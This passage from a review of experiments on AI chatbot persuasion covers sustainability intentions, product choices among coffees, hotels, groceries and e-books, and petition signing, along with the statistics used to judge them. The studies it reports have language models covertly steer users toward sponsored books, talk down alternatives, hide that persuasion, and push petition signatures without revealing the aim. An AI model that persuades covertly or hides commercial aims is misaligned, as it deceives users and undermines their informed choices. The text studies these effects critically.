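On a seven-point scale, intention averaged 6.06 among people who used the reasoning chatbot and 3.61 among people who used the ordinary one. The paper's subtitle refers to "user perceptions and behavior", but these scores measure stated intentions. Ebrahimi and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that future studies check whether people go on to buy eco-friendly products or use less energy.

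The difference is also suspiciously large. It is about 2.5 standard deviations, based on the spread within each group, whereas the successful experiments that Webb and Sheeran collected averaged 0.66. It would be surprising if a few minutes with a small language model had nearly four times the effect. In a follow-up by the same team, 128 people from an online panel used one chatbot or the other and described the experience in their own words. Users of the reasoning chatbot praised its reasoning more often and complained less about long or confusing answers, but the share who were positive overall did not differ reliably between the two groups.

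Ebrahimi and colleagues used a structural equation model, which is a set of linked equations, to connect the chatbot to intention. One part of the model combines several questionnaire items into an estimate of something that can't be observed directly, such as trust. Each item has a loading, which shows how closely the answers follow that estimate. "I have trust in the chatbot's responses" has a loading of 0.81. Squaring this gives 0.66, so about two-thirds of the variation in the answers reflects trust and the rest is noise or something else. "I find the chatbot to be easy to use" has a loading of only 0.57 on user-friendliness, so user-friendliness accounts for about a third of the variation in its answers.

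The other part of the model estimates the arrows. The number on an arrow is a path coefficient. It gives the average change in the variable at the arrow's head, in standard deviations, when the variable at its tail rises by one standard deviation and any others that point to the same place stay constant. For arrows that start at the chatbot, the change is simply from the ordinary version to the reasoning one. Multiplying the coefficients along a route gives an indirect effect:

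(chatbot → trust) × (trust → intention) = 1.105 × 0.238 ≈ 0.26

The reasoning chatbot raised trust by 1.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of trust was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in intention, so its estimated indirect effect on intention through trust was 0.26 standard deviations. The same calculation for usefulness gives 0.906 × 0.245, or 0.22. Ebrahimi and colleagues estimated eight such indirect effects, including ones through personalisation, mental overload and privacy concerns. All eight were statistically significant and in the predicted direction.

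The indirect effect is the product of two estimates that rest on different kinds of evidence. People were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the first estimate is the chatbot's causal effect on trust. The second estimate, the link between trust and intention, is a correlation because trust was not randomly assigned. People who trusted the chatbot more may have already differed from those who trusted it less before they used it. Multiplying the two estimates therefore does not establish that the chatbot changed intention by changing trust.

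### Across people and across conditions

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to read one of two versions of a chatbot's recommendation to eat lentils, one plain and one with stronger arguments. Each version gets equal numbers of people who dislike beans, don't mind them, or like them. Everyone rates their agreement with the recommendation and their intention to follow it from 1 to 7.

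| | Plain: agreement | Plain: intention | Stronger: agreement | Stronger: intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike beans | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Don't mind beans | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Like beans | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Average** | **4** | **4** | **5** | **4** |

Within each version, people who agree more always intend more strongly to act. When all the versions are pooled, agreement and intention correlate at 0.85, and each extra point of agreement goes with about 1.5 extra points of intention. The stronger arguments raised agreement by a full point but did not raise intention, although researchers might expect a rise of about 1.5 points from the pooled data.

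The correlation arises because people who like beans are more willing both to accept a case for lentils and to cook them. The stronger arguments made everyone accept the case a little more but did not make anyone like beans more.

A structural equation model can fail to show this. If the researchers draw arrows only from version to agreement and from agreement to intention, the indirect effect is 1 × 1.45 = 1.45 points, even though the version changed nobody's intention. If they add an arrow directly from version to intention, the total is correctly zero, because the arrow from agreement to intention becomes 2 and the new arrow becomes −2. But a reader might then conclude that the stronger arguments have some hidden quality that lowers intention by 2 points, when the arguments have no effect on intention.

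To learn whether persuasion changes people's plans, researchers have to compare similar people who received different amounts of it. They can do this by assigning people at random. If a chatbot recommends beans, for example, people who like beans will be about equally common in both groups. A comparison between people who agree with the chatbot and people who don't is mostly a comparison between people who like beans and people who dislike them, and their plans would have differed even without the chatbot.

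Comparing versions shows what effect a version had, but not how it produced that effect. If the stronger version had also included a recipe, and intention had risen, the recipe might have caused the increase. To separate the effects of the arguments and the recipe, researchers can vary them independently, or test many versions and see whether those that raise agreement most also raise intention most.

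Ebrahimi and colleagues' comparison between chatbots is evidence that displaying the reasoning raised stated intention among these IT specialists, although the size of the effect is hard to believe. The evidence that it did so through trust is much weaker, because someone who already cares about sustainability may both trust a sustainability chatbot more and have stronger intentions. The paths they report also don't include a direct one from the chatbot to intention, so the whole effect in their model has to pass through the eight impressions they measured.

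Azzini, Baroni and Celino (2025), in *A Conversational Approach to Well-being Awareness Creation and Behavioural Intention*, report a real case in which the two comparisons gave different results. Each participant talked to Allegra, a chat-based counsellor that promotes healthy habits, in one of three styles: formal, informal, or informal with multimedia. Participants who scored higher on motivation factors such as interest, trust and usefulness had stronger intentions to live healthily, but the style made no significant difference to the outcomes. This is weaker evidence than the lentil example, in which the stronger version did raise agreement, because a change of style that doesn't make people more interested can't show whether interest changes their plans.

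### Varying the conversation

Alavi and colleagues came closer to the right test by keeping the content the same and changing only its form. They wrote five arguments for recycling and five for public transport, and paired each with a fact. One was that recycling aluminium saves up to 95% of the energy needed to produce it new. The 43 participants got one topic as an essay, a conversation with a chatbot or a text-based game in which they played a character. The chatbot and the game kept track of which facts they had covered, so everyone who finished had seen all five.

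| | Essay | Chatbot | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the arguments convincing (1–5) | 3.92 | 4.08 | 3.38 |
| Enjoyed it (1–5) | 3.50 | 4.00 | 3.53 |
| Topic became more important to them | 29% | 79% | 14% |
| Believed more in its effectiveness | 57% | 69% | 36% |
| Intention rose | 29% | 29% | 21% |

Participants rated the chatbot the most convincing and enjoyable format, but there were so few of them that those differences could be due to chance. The chatbot was clearly better than both other formats at making the topic feel more important. Yet people who used it were no more likely than essay readers to say that their intention to recycle or take public transport had risen.

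The study is too small to show that the chatbot left intention unchanged, so it suggests at most an attitude–intention gap between conditions, which is the kind that matters for persuasion. The 29% is four people in a group of 14, and the result is compatible with a true difference of 30 percentage points between the chatbot and the essay in either direction.

Most participants also recycled often or used public transport regularly before the study began. Someone who already recycles everything can't intend to recycle more, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Alavi and colleagues repeated the analysis, adjusting for participants' earlier habits, and found much the same pattern. That adjustment helps if one group started out keener than another, but it doesn't remove the ceiling effect. A fairer test would use people who rarely recycle or take public transport.

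Persuasiveness and intention did move together in the experiment by Cox and colleagues. They asked 158 people to imagine two situations each, such as planning a fast-food dinner after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Participants typed what they meant to do, and a chatbot tried to talk them out of it. In the direct style, it told them what they should and should not do. In the polite style, it asked whether they had considered something else. In the style the researchers call verbal leakage, it appeared to let a disapproving remark slip and then corrected itself, often using "um" and "I mean".

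Cox and colleagues asked people to describe how the chatbot's reply had affected their original decision, rather than to rate their intentions. They wanted more detail than a rating would give, and they doubted that ratings of intention in an imagined situation would match real behaviour. One researcher, who did not know which chatbot style each person had encountered, then sorted the 316 answers into no change, considering a change, and changing. An answer like Tom's "I might try it" would probably have counted as considering a change.

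| | Direct | Verbal leakage | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness (1–7) | 2.62 | 3.00 | 3.44 |
| No change | 52% | 40% | 27% |
| Considering a change | 37% | 38% | 40% |
| Changing | 11% | 22% | 33% |

The polite chatbot was the most persuasive and produced the most changes of plan, which is evidence that the wording of a recommendation can affect intention. But two-thirds of the answers about it described no decision to change, and many participants called it bland or monotone. The chatbot that let things slip surprised people more, and some found it funny or compared it to a sarcastic friend, but it also made people angrier and led fewer to change their plans.

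Some participants' intentions did not match their agreement with the advice. One wanted to stay up and watch television after the direct chatbot advised against it, "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom. Another participant disliked the direct chatbot's tone but would probably have gone out to vote anyway, because the message was a useful reminder. Neither response would be visible in an average of agreement ratings.

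Open answers let participants agree with a recommendation and add reservations, but the situation is still imaginary. Someone who gives up an imaginary burger loses nothing and was never hungry for it, so people might change an imagined plan more readily than a real one. However, a person with a real diagnosis might take the advice more seriously than someone pretending to have one.

### What ratings can hide

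When each participant answers every question in the same few minutes, the answers tend to correlate for reasons unrelated to the recommendation. Some people circle high numbers whatever the question, and others are in a good mood or want to seem consistent. This shared-method correlation can make agreeing with a recommendation and intending to act on it look more closely connected than they are.

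The study by Ebrahimi and colleagues shows signs of this. The reasoning chatbot improved people's ratings on every item in the questionnaire. Concerns about privacy fell by 0.88 standard deviations, although the researchers describe the two chatbots as identical except for the displayed reasoning. Ratings of transparency, which the display should have affected most directly, rose less than ratings of trust (0.83 against 1.11). Participants also complained less about lengthy explanations, although the reasoning chatbot gave them more to read. People who were impressed by the chatbot probably rated it more favorably on every question, and perhaps also overstated their own intentions.

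Perceived knowledge and intention correlate at 0.83 in this study, so participants may barely have distinguished knowing how to consume sustainably from planning to do so. But part of the correlation comes from the wide gap between the two groups on both ratings.

Participants can also guess what the researchers hope to hear. Ebrahimi and colleagues invited people to use a "Sustainable Consumer Behavior App" and then asked whether they intended to consume sustainably. If everyone adds half a point to please the researchers, the averages are too high but the difference between conditions stays the same. The difference becomes unreliable when one version makes people more eager to please, for example because it seems to have taken more work to build or makes the study's purpose more obvious. Random assignment can't remove this bias, because the treatment itself causes it.

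In the study by Alavi and colleagues, nobody in any condition reported that the topic had become less important to them or that their intention had weakened. Perhaps this was true of everyone, but "less" is also an awkward answer to give to someone who has just made the case for recycling. The wording of the questions also matters. Chatbot users gave an average of 4.14 out of 5 to the statement that the experience had increased their motivation to act more sustainably, but only 29% said that their intention to do a particular act had risen. It is easy to agree that one feels motivated, since that doesn't commit a person to doing anything specific.

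Scores on vague intention items can rise without anyone having made a plan. The intention items in Ebrahimi and colleagues' questionnaire are much less specific than the theory of planned behaviour requires. One item is "When I purchase something, I will consider how sustainable it is." A person could do that by glancing at the label and then buying the usual brand. The question "How willing are you to watch this recommended movie?" specifies the film, but not whether the viewer would watch it tonight or only on a long flight with nothing else on.

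The remaining difficulty is that people may not know the reasons for their preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people who regularly handle email at work chose, 15 times each, which of two emails they would rather have an AI help them answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the importance of the sender and whether they were routine. Afterwards, participants ranked these four features by how much they had mattered.

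Participants ranked urgency highest, with an average rank of 2.06, but its correlation with how often they preferred help with an email was about zero. The correlation for effort was 0.60. Urgency came up in about 20% of the reasons participants gave at the time of a choice, but 66% of participants mentioned it when they looked back at the end. They may have been giving the reason that sounds most sensible for wanting help with an email, and a questionnaire at the end of a study encourages that kind of answer.

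Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it an inversion of people's preferences. Effort had an average rank of 2.18, so participants ranked it almost level with urgency. The zero correlation for urgency may also result from two opposite tendencies cancelling out, in which case urgency could have mattered a good deal for individual emails. People were fairly keen on help with urgent emails that were routine and much less keen when the emails were new to them, although that pattern was not statistically significant.

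Relying on participants' own rankings of the four features made predictions only slightly less accurate. A rule weighted by those rankings predicted 57.7% of their choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on the choices themselves. The difference between the worst and best rules was 27 choices out of 750. These choices were also hypothetical, since nobody had to send a reply.

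The finding still matters for research on advice, because a natural way to study the attitude–intention gap is to ask people why they don't plan to do what they agree is right. Tom might sincerely say that lentils take too long when the real obstacle is that he likes sausages. A chatbot that believed him would offer a quicker recipe, which wouldn't address that obstacle. Researchers can check such explanations by changing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether people's plans change. They can also give people real options and record what they pick, since ratings have sometimes failed to predict those choices.

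## Product-choice experiments

Three experiments recorded both what people thought of an AI's recommendation and which product they picked. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) varied the reasons an AI gave for choosing a coffee or a hotel. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) had people talk to an animated character about packaging and then choose between pictures of groceries. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book that they expected to receive. Some of them used a chatbot that had secret instructions to promote certain titles.

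### Choosing, valuing and using a product

A recommendation could change which product someone chooses without changing how much they value it or whether they use it. Suppose a supermarket offers Tom a free bag of either lentils or chickpeas, and he has to take one. If he takes the lentils, his choice shows only that he preferred them to the chickpeas. If he then refuses an offer of £1 for the bag, he values the lentils at more than £1, but he may still never cook them.

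Choices also differ in their consequences for the person choosing. Someone who clicks on a picture of a product gets nothing, so a careless click does no harm. If the person will receive the product as a prize, a careless choice means missing out on a better one. A buyer spends their own money and can also choose to buy nothing.

| Evidence | What the person gives up | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|
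| Click on a screen | Nothing | Halimeh and colleagues; Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn |
| Choice with a prize | The other products | Salvi and colleagues |
| Keeping the prize when offered cash | The cash | Salvi and colleagues |
| Purchase | Their own money | None of the three |
| Use | Time and effort | None of the three |

In all three experiments, participants had to pick one of the products on offer, whereas in ordinary life people can also choose none. The experiments can therefore show whether an AI changes which product people choose, but not whether it gets them to act at all.

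### Explanations that people found helpful but did not follow

Halimeh and colleagues asked 529 people which features they wanted in either an instant coffee or a Vienna hotel, such as a dark roast or a pool, and which mattered most. Software then found four products that matched each person's main wishes equally well. Two of the four had a green feature (environmentally friendly packaging for coffee, an environmental certificate for hotels). A language model wrote a two-sentence explanation for each product, and people were randomly assigned to read one of four kinds of explanation.

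The preference-only explanations described how well each product fitted the person's wishes and did not mention the environment. Plain disclosure added a statement of the green feature, for example "It is also recommended for its Green Key certification." Framing added a benefit, for example that the certificate means the hotel "actively reduces environmental harm". The social-norm explanations added that other people had made the same choice, for example that "Many guests booking in this area have also chosen this hotel" for its certificate.

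Participants saw no prices or real brand names. They clicked on the product they found most appealing and then rated the explanations and the decision on scales from 1 to 7. The ratings below are adjusted for differences between the groups, such as age and concern for nature.

| | Preference only | Plain disclosure | Framing | Social norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a greener product | 51% | 54% | 69% | 67% |
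| Explanations helped them choose | 5.34 | 5.81 | 5.84 | 5.74 |
| Sustainability information had an impact | 4.01 | 5.21 | 5.68 | 5.34 |
| Choice was difficult | 3.60 | 3.39 | 2.76 | 3.20 |
| Satisfied with their choice | 5.78 | 5.85 | 5.85 | 5.82 |

People found plain disclosure almost exactly as helpful as framing, but plain disclosure barely changed what they chose. The pattern was similar for coffee and hotels. The estimate for plain disclosure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of about 41% to 65% choosing the green option. The direct comparison is firmer. Compared with plain disclosure, framing multiplied the odds of a green choice by 2.2, and the social norm by 1.75.

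The ratings and the choices conflict less than they first appear to. The questions about impact included how convincing people found the sustainability information, which the preference-only group had not read, so its low score was almost inevitable. The four kinds of explanation also ranked in the same order on impact ratings as on choices, but the changes differed in size. Between plain disclosure and the social norm, the impact rating rose by only 0.13 points, while the share of green choices rose by 13 percentage points.

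Halimeh and colleagues attribute the result to how close the choice was. All four products suited the person, so people had little reason to prefer one, and a stated benefit or the example of other guests gave them a simple rule for choosing. As evidence, they note that people found the choice easier with framing and with the social norm, but not reliably easier with plain disclosure. They conclude that the explanations changed how people decided without changing what they believed.

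The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin because none of the five ratings the researchers analysed measured beliefs about the products. Someone who has never heard of Green Key learns little from its name but learns something from the claim that it reduces environmental harm. The social-norm texts also contained a new claim about what other customers had done. The language model seems to have made these claims up, since it received the product's features and the person's preferences but no booking records. The researchers checked only the environmental statements for accuracy. Participants also rated the difficulty of the choice after making it, so deciding quickly may have made it seem easy in retrospect.

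The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that wording can influence a hypothetical choice between products that suit a person about equally well. The greener products also had a visible badge in every version except the preference-only one, and a pilot suggested that text alone had a much weaker effect. A greener coffee that cost £1 more would be a harder test.

### Talking characters and packaging

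Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn tested whether it matters who argues for sustainable consumption. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups held a spoken conversation with an animated character: a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and a control group had no conversation. The conversations lasted at least five minutes, and the AI had the same facts about packaging in all of them.

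Before and after, participants chose between two products in each of four categories: snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit. Both products in a pair cost the same, but one had less packaging, so a person could make 0 to 4 sustainable choices. Participants also answered six questions about their environmental attitudes as consumers, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives each group's difference from the control group. Differences in bold remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

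| | Sustainable choices (0–4) | Environmental attitudes (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | **+0.49** | **+0.36** |
| Greta Thunberg | **+0.61** | +0.22 |
| Emma Watson | **+0.48** | +0.14 |
| Unnamed woman | **+0.40** | +0.06 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 |

All four talking characters led people to make more sustainable choices, but only the whale raised environmental attitudes above those of the control group. The unnamed woman is the clearest example of a character that changed people's choices without changing their attitudes. She had no special identity, and her instructions closely matched the text chatbot's. Her advantage over the chatbot probably came from the face, the voice or the spoken conversation, but the experiment can't separate these.

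How unique the whale appears depends partly on the comparison group. The whale, Thunberg and Watson all raised attitudes compared with the text chatbot, and the difference between the whale and Thunberg groups was small enough that it could be due to chance. Even for the unnamed woman, the confidence interval includes a rise of up to about a quarter of a point.

The principle of compatibility could explain the mismatch. The attitude questions concerned green consumption in general, while the choices concerned the packaging of four particular products. People might have started to dislike plastic shampoo bottles without changing their attitude to green consumption in general. A question about buying products with less packaging would have better tested whether choices changed without a matching change in attitude.

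The task also made the sustainable choice easy. Participants had just spent five minutes on sustainable consumption, and the products differed mainly in packaging. Because participants neither paid for the products nor received them, they could please the researchers without giving anything up. Even the control group, which had no conversation between the two rounds, made 0.57 more sustainable choices the second time. The whale group made 1.00 more, so over half of that increase might have happened without talking to the whale.

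None of the conversations significantly changed how much of a study bonus people pledged to a climate cause, or how willing they were to share climate information. The Campbell paradigm would predict this if giving up money is much harder than clicking on a different bar of soap.

About two months later, 287 of the 576 participants returned and repeated the task before having another conversation. The products were in the same four categories, but details such as the colour of the soap had changed. People in the whale group made 0.66 more sustainable choices on average than the control group, and no other group differed reliably from the control. Attitudes no longer differed reliably from the control in any group, but the estimate for the whale group was still +0.29 (interval −0.04 to 0.62), so the whale's effect on attitudes may have persisted.

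The follow-up is weak evidence that one conversation with a whale character changes choices for two months. Participants could talk to the same character again before the follow-up, which can't separate the effects of the two conversations. Among the people who returned, the whale group's average was 2.86 right after the first conversation and 3.24 at the follow-up. A second conversation or more practice might explain the rise, which the fading memory of a single conversation normally would not.

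Half the original participants were also missing from the follow-up. Those who returned were older and more conscientious on average than those who didn't, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. The whale didn't clearly outperform the other characters either. Its advantage over their average was 0.33 choices, with an interval from just below zero to 0.66. The follow-up measured the same kind of click as before, so it can't show whether anyone bought less packaging in a shop.

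### A chatbot that promotes a book

Salvi and colleagues gave people more reason to choose carefully, because participants expected to receive the book they picked. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 well-liked titles, with an average price of $7.40. For each person, software randomly selected a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so sponsorship had nothing to do with quality. People who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

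One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading language models of early 2026. In the placement version, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the persuasion version, it had instructions to steer people towards the sponsored book without admitting it. A labelled version added a warning and a "Sponsored" tag, and a subtle version told the model to hide its persuasion as well as it could.

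| | Search | Chat, placement | Chat, persuasion | Persuasion, labelled | Persuasion, subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a sponsored book | 22.4% | 26.8% | 61.2% | 55.5% | 40.7% |
| Kept the book over $1 | 33.1% | 30.3% | 37.6% | 38.7% | 38.2% |
| Change in keeping after debriefing (points) | −1.2 | −3.2 | −5.2 | −5.0 | −5.2 |
| Noticed any bias | 11.7% | 10.7% | 22.3% | 39.9% | 14.6% |

The persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The chat format explains little of this increase, because a chatbot that only listed the sponsored book first led about as many people to choose it as the search page did. The results did not differ reliably between the five models.

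The chatbot praised the sponsored books and linked them to the reader's tastes, but it also talked down the others by adding caveats or describing them flatly in a few words. People were more likely to choose the sponsored book in conversations where the model talked down the others more. These tactics may not have caused the choices, because each model adapted its tactics to the person it was talking to. If they did, many people may have chosen the sponsored book because the alternatives sounded dull, without being especially convinced by the case for it.

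People rated the overall experience higher in the chat groups (4.03 to 4.16 on a five-point scale) than in the search group (3.85). Satisfaction was also slightly higher in the chat groups, although after correction the difference was reliable only for the placement and persuasion versions. But the chat groups were no more confident that the book was a good fit, averaging 3.76 to 3.84 compared with 3.85 for the search group, and none was reliably more likely to say that they would read it within a month.

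### Did the readers want their books?

After the task, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Only 30% to 39% of each group kept it, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot had produced "genuine conviction". They argue that people who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have given up their books more readily than people who had chosen without persuasion.

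The result counts against the idea that the persuaded readers disliked their books. But the groups could also have kept their books at equal rates because hardly anyone was very attached to them. Most people in every group preferred $1 to a book they had just chosen from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash.

The books may also have been nearly interchangeable. They came from lists of readers' favourites, and the chatbot offered five that matched each request. If people would have been equally happy with any of the five, the chatbot could change which book they chose without changing how much they valued their choice. They would then keep their books at the usual rate, whether or not they felt strongly about the title they had chosen.

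The average could also hide a drop among the people whose choice the chatbot changed. Compared with search, persuasion raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 38.8 percentage points, so it probably redirected about 39 people in 100. The other 61 would have chosen a similar book anyway. The persuasion group's keep rate was 4.6 points higher than the search group's, but the confidence interval runs from −4.7 to 13.8. At the bottom of that interval, the persuasion group would keep 28.4% of its books. If the 61 people kept theirs at the search group's rate of 33.1%, the rate among the redirected people would be:

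(28.4 − 0.612 × 33.1) ÷ 0.388 ≈ 21%

The same calculation gives 45% with the observed keep rate and 69% with the top of the interval. The data are therefore consistent with the chatbot having made people either much less or much more attached to their books.

In the debriefing, the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books. Participants could then change their choice between the book and $1. Among people who had kept their book, about 17% of the persuasion group (26 of roughly 152) now took the cash, compared with 8% of the search group (10 of about 133). A few people in each group switched the other way. Salvi and colleagues stress that most of the persuaded readers who had kept their books still wanted them. But the persuasion group's small lead over the search group almost vanished, with final keep rates of 32.4% and 31.8%. Some of the books' appeal may have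 depended on not knowing about the promotion, or people may have wanted to punish a chatbot that had misled them.

Participants' stated plans to read the book are even harder to reconcile with conviction. The persuasion group rated their likelihood of reading it within a month at 4.29 out of 5 on average, where 4 meant "likely" and 5 "very likely", but 62% of them gave up the book for a dollar. Even if everyone who kept the book had answered 5, those who took the cash would still have averaged about 3.9. Some may have planned to keep the dollar and borrow the book from a library, but many others had probably said they would read a book they didn't want very much.

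Researchers could better measure how much people value the book by offering each person a range of sums and recording the lowest one for which they would give it up. They could measure use by checking whether people opened it. Salvi and colleagues could not check this because practical problems kept them from delivering the e-books, so they paid people the retail price instead. They learned of the problem only after collecting the data, so it could not have affected anyone's choice. Their experiment is good evidence that an AI can redirect a choice between similar products when the choice has modest real consequences. It does not show that the AI would make people spend their own money or read what they chose.

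### Noticing the promotion

Few participants realised that the chatbot was steering them. In the persuasion group, 22.3% said that they had noticed any bias, although 61.2% had chosen a sponsored book. When those who noticed bias named the books they thought were favoured, an average of 80% were sponsored. Instructing the chatbot to be subtle lowered the share who noticed to 14.6%, close to the level for the search page, but also cut its persuasive advantage over search from 39 percentage points to 18.

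In the labelled version, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and the sponsored books carried a tag. The share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 4, so the label may have had a useful effect that the experiment was too small to detect. More than half the group still chose a sponsored book, so labelling did not remove the chatbot's influence.

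Only 39.9% of the labelled group reported any bias, despite the warning. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the tag as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. That is plausible, since a tag on one book doesn't reveal that the chatbot is also talking down the other four. The models sometimes even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The figure may also be low because the question asked whether people had noticed "any bias", and some may not have used that word for promotion that the researchers had openly announced. Others may have noticed the promotion and not minded, because the book appealed to them.

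The labelled group's keep rate fell by 5.0 points after the debriefing, about as much as in the groups without labels. The researchers infer that people learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels. But the debriefing also described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have made people less willing to keep their books regardless of what they already knew.

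Because the experiment tested the warning and the tag together, it can't show what either does alone or whether different wording would work better. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026), a position paper on commercial influence in AI answers, calls for experiments that vary the presence, wording and placement of labels. It proposes disclosing a commercial connection in the answer itself when the connection affects the evidence or how the AI presents it. It also warns that too many labels could backfire, for example by making people distrust sound information.

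Users can also change what the AI tells them. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), researchers added a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's message. This removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve language models tested, but did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. The experiment tested the models' answers, not people's choices. A shopper would also have to think of making the request, and most people persuaded by Salvi and colleagues' chatbot had not noticed anything to guard against.

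## Petition and donation experiments with an AI told to persuade

Unlike the product choices, a petition or a charity appeal leaves people free to do nothing, which makes it a better test of whether an AI can get people to act. Agreeing with a cause also takes little effort, and many people who oppose child poverty have never signed a petition about it.

### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments in the UK, one in September 2025 with 8,000 participants and one in March 2026 with 9,950. Some people took part in both, so the total was 14,779 adults. Each participant got one of eight real petitions at random, on subjects such as nuclear war, voting reform and the suffering of mother pigs. They rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it from 1 to 7, then exchanged messages with a leading language model for about seven minutes. The researchers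 told the model to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group, about a fifth of participants, instead discussed a neutral subject with the model, such as fluoride or artificial sweeteners.

Participants then rated their support again, and the researchers asked whether they wanted to sign. To sign, those who said yes had to open the petition page, enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and click "Sign this petition". They could stop at any point, and only those who completed every step counted as having signed, so the count excluded people who only stated an intention to sign.

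The conversation with the AI raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used newer models, different instructions and two new petitions. Better instructions can't explain the whole increase, because the effect of one instruction used in both experiments, to give facts about the issue, also grew from about 12 points to 16.

The first experiment recorded three other kinds of behaviour, all of which benefited the organisation behind the petition:

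| Behaviour | Effect of the conversation |
|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points |
| Left a donation with the organisation when offered a switch to another charity | +11.3 points |
| Share of their own bonus that people donated | +4.9 points |
| Clicks on a dull task that raised 3p each (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks |

The effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. The effect on donations was reliable but came to only about 8p per person. Under the Campbell paradigm, the effect should be smaller for acts that require more money or effort. Another possible explanation, based on the principle of compatibility, is that the AI was arguing for a signature and not for a donation.

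Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petition signing, including some with face-to-face canvassers, and found that their own effects were similar to or larger than most. But they had paid people to take part in the conversation. Outside a survey, most people would probably leave if a chatbot raised a topic such as mother pigs.

### Eight ways to ask

In the second experiment, the AI used one of eight strategies, most of which drew on psychological theories of how to turn good intentions into action.

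| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Effect on signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Pick freely from the other seven | +23.7 |
| If–then plans | Settle when, where and how the person would act | +21.2 |
| Rising commitment | Lead the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | +20.6 |
| Emotion | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
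| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Facts about impact | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Give evidence that the cause is important and urgent | +16.2 |

The worst of the eight strategies raised signing by 16.2 points, and the best raised it by only 7.5 points more. Most of the effect must therefore come from something all eight had in common. They all brought up the petition, asked for a signature and kept the person's attention on the cause for several minutes. Neither experiment had a condition in which the AI simply asked people to sign without giving reasons, so it is unclear how much the persuasion added to the request.

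The strategies felt different to participants. Afterwards, people rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they had experienced each strategy's intended effect, such as guilt about inaction or having a clear plan, and each strategy generally scored highest on its own effect. Signing rates were still fairly similar across strategies.

The signing page appeared about a minute after the conversation, so the result for if–then plans is weak evidence about whether such plans help people act later.

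### Effects on attitudes and effects on signing

The conversations also changed attitudes. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations and support for the organisation by 0.18. Hackenburg and colleagues then compared conditions to see whether those that changed attitudes most also increased signing most.

Larger effects on support for the petition did not reliably come with larger effects on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instruction) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

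The mismatch between effects on attitudes and effects on petition signing was clearest when the AI was told to use facts about the issue. In the first experiment, this instruction raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other persuasive instructions, but the two had about the same effect on signing. In the second, it was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes and the least effective for getting people to sign.

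How much people felt they had learned followed the same pattern. Participants rated this from 0 to 100, and the researchers correlated each condition's average with its effects:

| Correlation of felt learning with | First experiment (15 conditions) | Second experiment (8 strategies) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support for the petition | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

A campaign that chose its chatbot by how much people said they had learned, or how far they said they now agreed, would have picked the version that gave facts about the issue. In the second experiment, that version got about 4 fewer signatures per 100 conversations than the average of the other versions.

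An AI told to supply more facts gained no extra signatures from them, but facts about the issue still raised signing by 16 points. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that information drives changes in attitudes but not in behaviour.

The measure of attitude also matters, because the principle of compatibility holds that attitudes predict a behavior better when they are about that specific behavior. Participants rated the petition rather than the act of signing it. A strategy's effect on attitudes to signing might have matched its effect on signatures much better.

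### How much the correlations can show

A correlation across 15 or 8 conditions is weak evidence for a general claim. Each strategy's effect on signing is estimated from about 1,000 people, so the estimates contain small random errors that make any true correlation harder to detect.

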